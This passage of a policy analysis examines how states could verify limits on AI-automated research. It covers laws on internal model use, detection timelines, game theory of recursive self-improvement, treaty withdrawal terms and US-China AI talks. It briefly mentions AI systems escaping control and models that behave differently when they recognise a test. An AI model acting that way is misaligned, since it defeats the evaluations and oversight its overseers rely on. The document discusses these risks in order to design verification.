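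The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September covers more of the development process. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor models during training as well as deployment. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments requires a company to stop using a model until its auditor has finished.

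### Internal use in American law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer decides for itself whether to use a model extensively inside the company and can start before sending the state its next risk summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for developing and testing the model, so the ban could arguably have covered using a model to research its successor. Amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's.

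Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the duties in an earlier federal draft, including those on internal use, as largely mirroring the state laws. The FRONTIER Act adds a power to stop internal use.

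| Law | Decision to use a model internally | Reports on internal use | Government power to suspend internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer explains how it decides on extensive use | Summaries every three months by default | No specific power |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | No specific power |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer explains how it decides on any use | Large developers report catastrophic risks | Temporary emergency orders |

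The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, drops California's vague word "extensively". But it still defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, and requires a public report only before or at deployment. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. An update that made an internal model much better at research might therefore not count as a substantial modification, even though a treaty would need to treat the updated model as a new generation.

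The strongest part of the proposal is an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The largest developers would also have to give continuing access to a licensed private organisation, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Secretary.

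These limits would make it harder for an official to keep a model idle indefinitely. A provisional order issued on day 30 of the example inspection would last until day 75, long enough for inspectors to finish. But the Secretary would need evidence of imminent danger to issue one, and an unfinished inspection would not be enough. The bill therefore allows a model to be used by default and lets the government interrupt that use.

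The Act would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. Its summary names SB 53 and RAISE among such state laws, so Congress could replace their internal-use provisions without making any developer wait for an inspection.

### Making research use wait

Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies must measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment. They also warn that a government could abuse powers over AI research to slow every company except one it favours, and a rival state would have even more reason to do so.

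An agreement could reduce this danger by setting different defaults for different uses. If inspectors missed a deadline after receiving full access, the developer could run the model on isolated computers and use it for a small amount of supervised research. The developer would need a finding before the model wrote training data, directed experiments or changed the software that monitors other models. If the governments still disagreed on day 60, the arbiter could decide whether the model had passed the tests both states had agreed on. The arbiter would have more authority than if it ruled only on access, but without that authority either government could keep the model out of research by refusing to accept a finding.

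## What a state could gain by cheating, and whether rivals would agree

A state that secretly breaks an agreement keeps gaining until its rival finds out and responds. For this reason, nuclear inspectors base how often they check a material on how long a violator would need to turn it into weapon parts, so that other governments learn of a diversion while they can still act. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this timely detection.

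| Material | Time to make weapon parts from it | Agency's goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals match the conversion times only roughly. A state could shape diverted plutonium metal in ten days, so the agency could meet its goal and still report the loss weeks too late. But conversion times depend on chemistry and metalwork, so they change little over decades. The equivalent time for AI depends on the speed of the violator's research, and automation could shorten it repeatedly while an agreement was in force. Governments also can't take back a training method that a rival's researchers have learned,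 the way they can recover plutonium and put it under seal.

### How much progress a state could hide

A first estimate of the gain from cheating is:

Hidden progress = days before detection × speed-up

The speed-up is how many times faster the hidden research goes than AI research does today. With a speed-up of ten, a state could make eight months of progress in about 24 days. If it went undetected for 36 days, the earlier estimate for an inspection by AI systems, it would make about a year of progress.

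Its rival would be making progress too, though. If the rival kept working at today's pace, the cheating state would gain nine days on it for every day the cheating went undetected, and would need 27 days to gain eight months.

| Days before detection | Progress at twice today's pace | Lead gained on a rival at today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace | Lead gained on a rival at today's pace |
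|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 28 days | 14 days | 140 days | 126 days |
| 36 | 72 days | 36 days | 360 days | 324 days |
| 60 | 120 days | 60 days | 600 days | 540 days |
| 150 | 300 days | 150 days | 1,500 days | 1,350 days |

The last row applies if inspectors come every 90 days, take 60 days to reach a finding, and the state starts cheating just after they leave.

A twofold speed-up is far less dangerous. The state would gain only one day on its rival each day, so it would need eight months to build an eight-month lead. To keep any hidden lead below three months, inspectors would have to detect a twofold speed-up within 91 days, and a tenfold one within about 10 days.

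These figures are for a state that reaches full speed on the first day and has enough chips to stay there. A secret project using 1% of a country's chips would probably not achieve a tenfold speed-up. The state would be more likely to do so by misusing its declared data centres, where inspectors have the best chance of noticing it.

The assumed pace of research on the first day matters even more. In the average case of Chan and colleagues' feedback model, research starts at today's pace and takes about 17 months to become ten times faster. A state that began this process in secret would make only about 37 days of progress, measured at today's pace, in its first 36 days. It would need roughly a year to gain eight months on a rival that stayed at today's pace. If the model is even roughly right, inspectors would have plenty of time to catch a state starting from scratch.

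The danger is greater if a state already has systems that can do research ten times faster and is holding them back under the agreement, because it could return to full speed almost overnight. Fast detection therefore becomes more important the longer a limit on pace lasts, since each side may gain more capable models and more chips that it isn't using for research.

Detecting hidden research doesn't stop it. If inspectors needed 36 days to find a violation and governments needed another 90 to agree on a response, a state working at ten times today's pace would by then have made as much progress as today's pace would produce in almost three and a half years.

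The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at up to eight months, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes about seven. The gap may be closing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Public test scores are weak evidence about unreleased models, but if the true gap is small, either state could take the lead with a fairly short violation.

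### When each side would rather hold back

Whether a state would want to cheat depends on how dangerous it thinks fast research is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) considers two parties, which could be companies or countries, that must each decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement. In this process, successive AI systems each build a better one.

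A party that begins gains 1 but also causes an expected harm of r, which both parties suffer equally. If both begin, the harms add up. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B begins | B holds back |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A begins** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A holds back** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

A changes its own result by 1 − r if it begins, whatever B does. If r is 3/4, each side gains 1/4 by beginning. But if both begin, each ends up with −1/2, which is worse than the zero each gets if both hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both sides are better off when both begin, so they have no reason to sign an agreement. If r is above 1, a side that begins hurts itself more than it gains, so both should hold back even without an agreement.

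The result changes if the two processes share the same risk, as they would if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. A second process then adds no danger. With r at 3/2, neither side would start alone, because it would lose 1/2. But once one side has started, the other faces the same harm whether or not it joins, and it gains the benefit by starting too. Both holding back and both going ahead are therefore stable outcomes.

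Conitzer compares this to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles anyway, the other loses nothing by lighting some too. He thinks they would both light candles mainly out of habit, because they used to light candles too small to start a fire. AI developers may similarly expect each other to press ahead because they always have.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two versions. The problem would disappear only if the risks overlapped much less than completely. If the second process added half as much harm as the first, and r stayed at 3/2, a party would still do slightly better by joining a rival that had already begun.

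Inspection serves a different purpose in each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to deter cheating. With r at 3/4, cheating gains 1/4, so if inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 1/2. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 2.5, or two and a half times the whole benefit of self-improvement. Late detection may not deter cheating at all, because the state may by then be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

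When the risk is shared and r is above 1, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so inspection only has to reassure each side that the other is doing so. A state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above 1/r. That threshold is about 67% when r is 3/2 and 33% when r is 3. Fairly imperfect inspections might provide enough confidence in the second case. States that fear self-improvement most therefore need the least accurate verification, but they also have the most to lose if they are wrong about each other.

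In Conitzer's examples, one party's decision to begin affects the other only through the shared risk. Military rivals would probably also count each other's success as a loss. If that loss were as large as the benefit of their own success, they would face a prisoner's dilemma at every r below 1, even where two parties indifferent to each other's success would both gladly go ahead.

The two governments may also disagree about r. If one estimates it at 1/4 and the other at 3/2, better inspections won't persuade the first to negotiate, because it would rather both sides begin than both hold back. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to say what r is.

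### Leaving the agreement

A state will hesitate to join an agreement it can't leave, but its rival gains little security from one that either side can abandon overnight. Finke examines how to balance these concerns in an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits the computing power used in training. Finke pessimistically assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some proposals would instead give each side a key that the other's data centres need to keep running, which would be a much stronger guarantee if anyone could build it securely.

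Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

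The four-month figure is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the agreement's members and starts building. The fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could be free of the limits before the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

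This reasoning applies when construction takes longer than research. Under automated research, an outsider that already had a data centre might overtake the members through better software in much less than four months. But a shorter notice period would give each member less warning that another was about to leave. The parties could partly resolve this by letting members suspend the limits together, at a few days' notice, when they agree that an outsider is catching up. A member leaving alone would still have to give the longer notice.

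Earlier treaties required much longer notice of withdrawal when the weapons took longer to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years, which was reasonable for battleships. START I required six months and New START three.

Inspections also have to continue at full strength until the notice period ends. Otherwise a state could give notice, shut out the inspectors and spend four months on unrestricted research. If research ran at ten times today's pace, those four months would produce as much progress as 40 months do now.

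A state that catches its rival cheating shouldn't have to wait out a four-month notice period before responding. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one side of a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. An AI agreement would need to define a material breach and specify how soon the injured state may restart its own research. If a state could restart on suspicion alone, there would effectively be no notice period.

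North Korea showed how a state can exploit loose wording in a treaty. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should explicitly require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again before leaving.

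The phrase "extraordinary events" doesn't restrain a determined government much either. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, mainly because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states. Finke rates the clause high on preserving sovereignty but low on accuracy, meaning that a state's decision to leave is weak evidence of whether the danger has passed. Accepting that inaccuracy may be necessary to get governments to sign.

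If the agreement had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last months preparing data, code and chips for a training run on the first permitted day. Inspectors would have to watch for preparations that broke no rule. Finke found that none of the treaties in the survey stated what conditions would complete its work and end the whole treaty, so negotiators would have few examples to copy.

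### What inspection gives away

Any inspection that lets a rival see a developer's code, training records or weights gives away secrets. Advocates of Whole-Lab Inspection reply that the two governments can already steal these secrets.

The AI Frontiers commentary concludes that a country racing ahead would still lose its secrets and bring its rival's algorithms up to the same level. Employees move between companies, publish their research and share breakthroughs on company Slack channels. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware before it reaches the data centre.

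This argument is partly convincing. Nobody has shown that an AI company can keep a determined state out, and the AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese companies currently benefit from American models and algorithms. If theft is easy, the loss from letting inspectors in is smaller than it seems. A state would also gain less by cheating, because its rival could steal the results.

But China probably cannot steal everything, since its best models lag by several months, though a shortage of chips could explain some of that gap. Theft is also usually partial. A spy may copy some code without the failed experiments that explain why it works, while an inspector could read both and question the staff. Companies can also improve their defences against spies, but an agreement would oblige them to keep admitting inspectors.

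Faster research makes secrecy more valuable. A thief who obtains each discovery 30 days late is now a month behind, but if research ran ten times faster, the same delay would leave the thief behind by ten months of research at today's pace. Inspectors who read the logs every day could remove nearly all of that lag, so the claim that inspection changes little becomes weaker just as automated research makes inspection more necessary.

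The leading state would also lose more from inspection. If the United States had a seven-month lead, Chinese inspectors could learn methods that their own companies don't have, while American inspectors would find fewer such methods. The Americans might learn more about China's supply of chips, which Beijing could consider just as sensitive. Each state would also see how the other's security systems work, which would help it commit theft or sabotage if the agreement failed.

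How much the leading state loses by sharing its lead with inspectors depends on how long the agreement lasts. If the agreement holds, the leader loses less because it can't use its lead to race ahead. If it collapses in the second year, the leader has given away its advantage for very little. The leader therefore has a reason to begin with sealed computers, hashes and auditors from third countries, and to allow broad access only after the limits have held for some time. Broad access is the most thorough form of inspection and needs the least new technology, but the leader would probably accept it last.

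AI Frontiers argues that if a rival refused inspection, a state could pressure it by restricting chip exports, sabotaging suppliers or corrupting training runs through cyberattacks. The threat might discourage cheating, but it would be dangerous when inspectors were unsure, because a government could attack a data centre over a gap in the accounts that had an innocent cause.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

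The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that Washington writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions limits or inspections.

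The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Shared testing methods would help inspectors, who need both governments to accept the same tests. The incident channel was less developed. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

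Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. In one sentence he applied this both to "any" military decisions and to "major military actions", and the two phrases could mean quite different things.

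VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. For now the agreement is a shared statement of principle, and if one state broke it, the other would have no agreed way to find out.

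Another round of the AI dialogue, led through the same trade channel, was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. News outlets had not widely reported any outcome by early December.

American officials have said they don't want to give up their lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent said in the same CNBC interview. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations. But Trump also ruled out any that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". In Conitzer's terms, a government would talk this way if it thought the benefits of going ahead exceeded the harm to itself, or if it greatly feared that its rival would get there first.

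Beijing's position on a slowdown is less clear than some reports suggest. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published essays urging more caution. Prominent Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong later rejected their calls to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, as saying development matters more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and market conditions, not on calls from powerful people with their own interests. These views probably carry weight in Beijing, but neither man was announcing government policy.

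A slowdown would also be awkward for the state in second place. If the United States and China both froze their models at the present level, China would stay behind, but if the limit let China catch up first, the United States would lose the lead its officials have promised to protect. The two governments could agree more easily if neither were ahead, or if both came to believe that fast research would harm even the winner.

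Several American experts favour starting with smaller steps. At a Brookings event in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data, according to China Daily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges that require no binding limits, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Inspectors will need a way to test such models before a rival can rely on their findings.

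The Chinese experts also left some room for agreement. Gong proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, which would fit the planned channel. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, rather than slow AI development as a whole. Many American safety researchers would share that aim, but such a restriction would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips.
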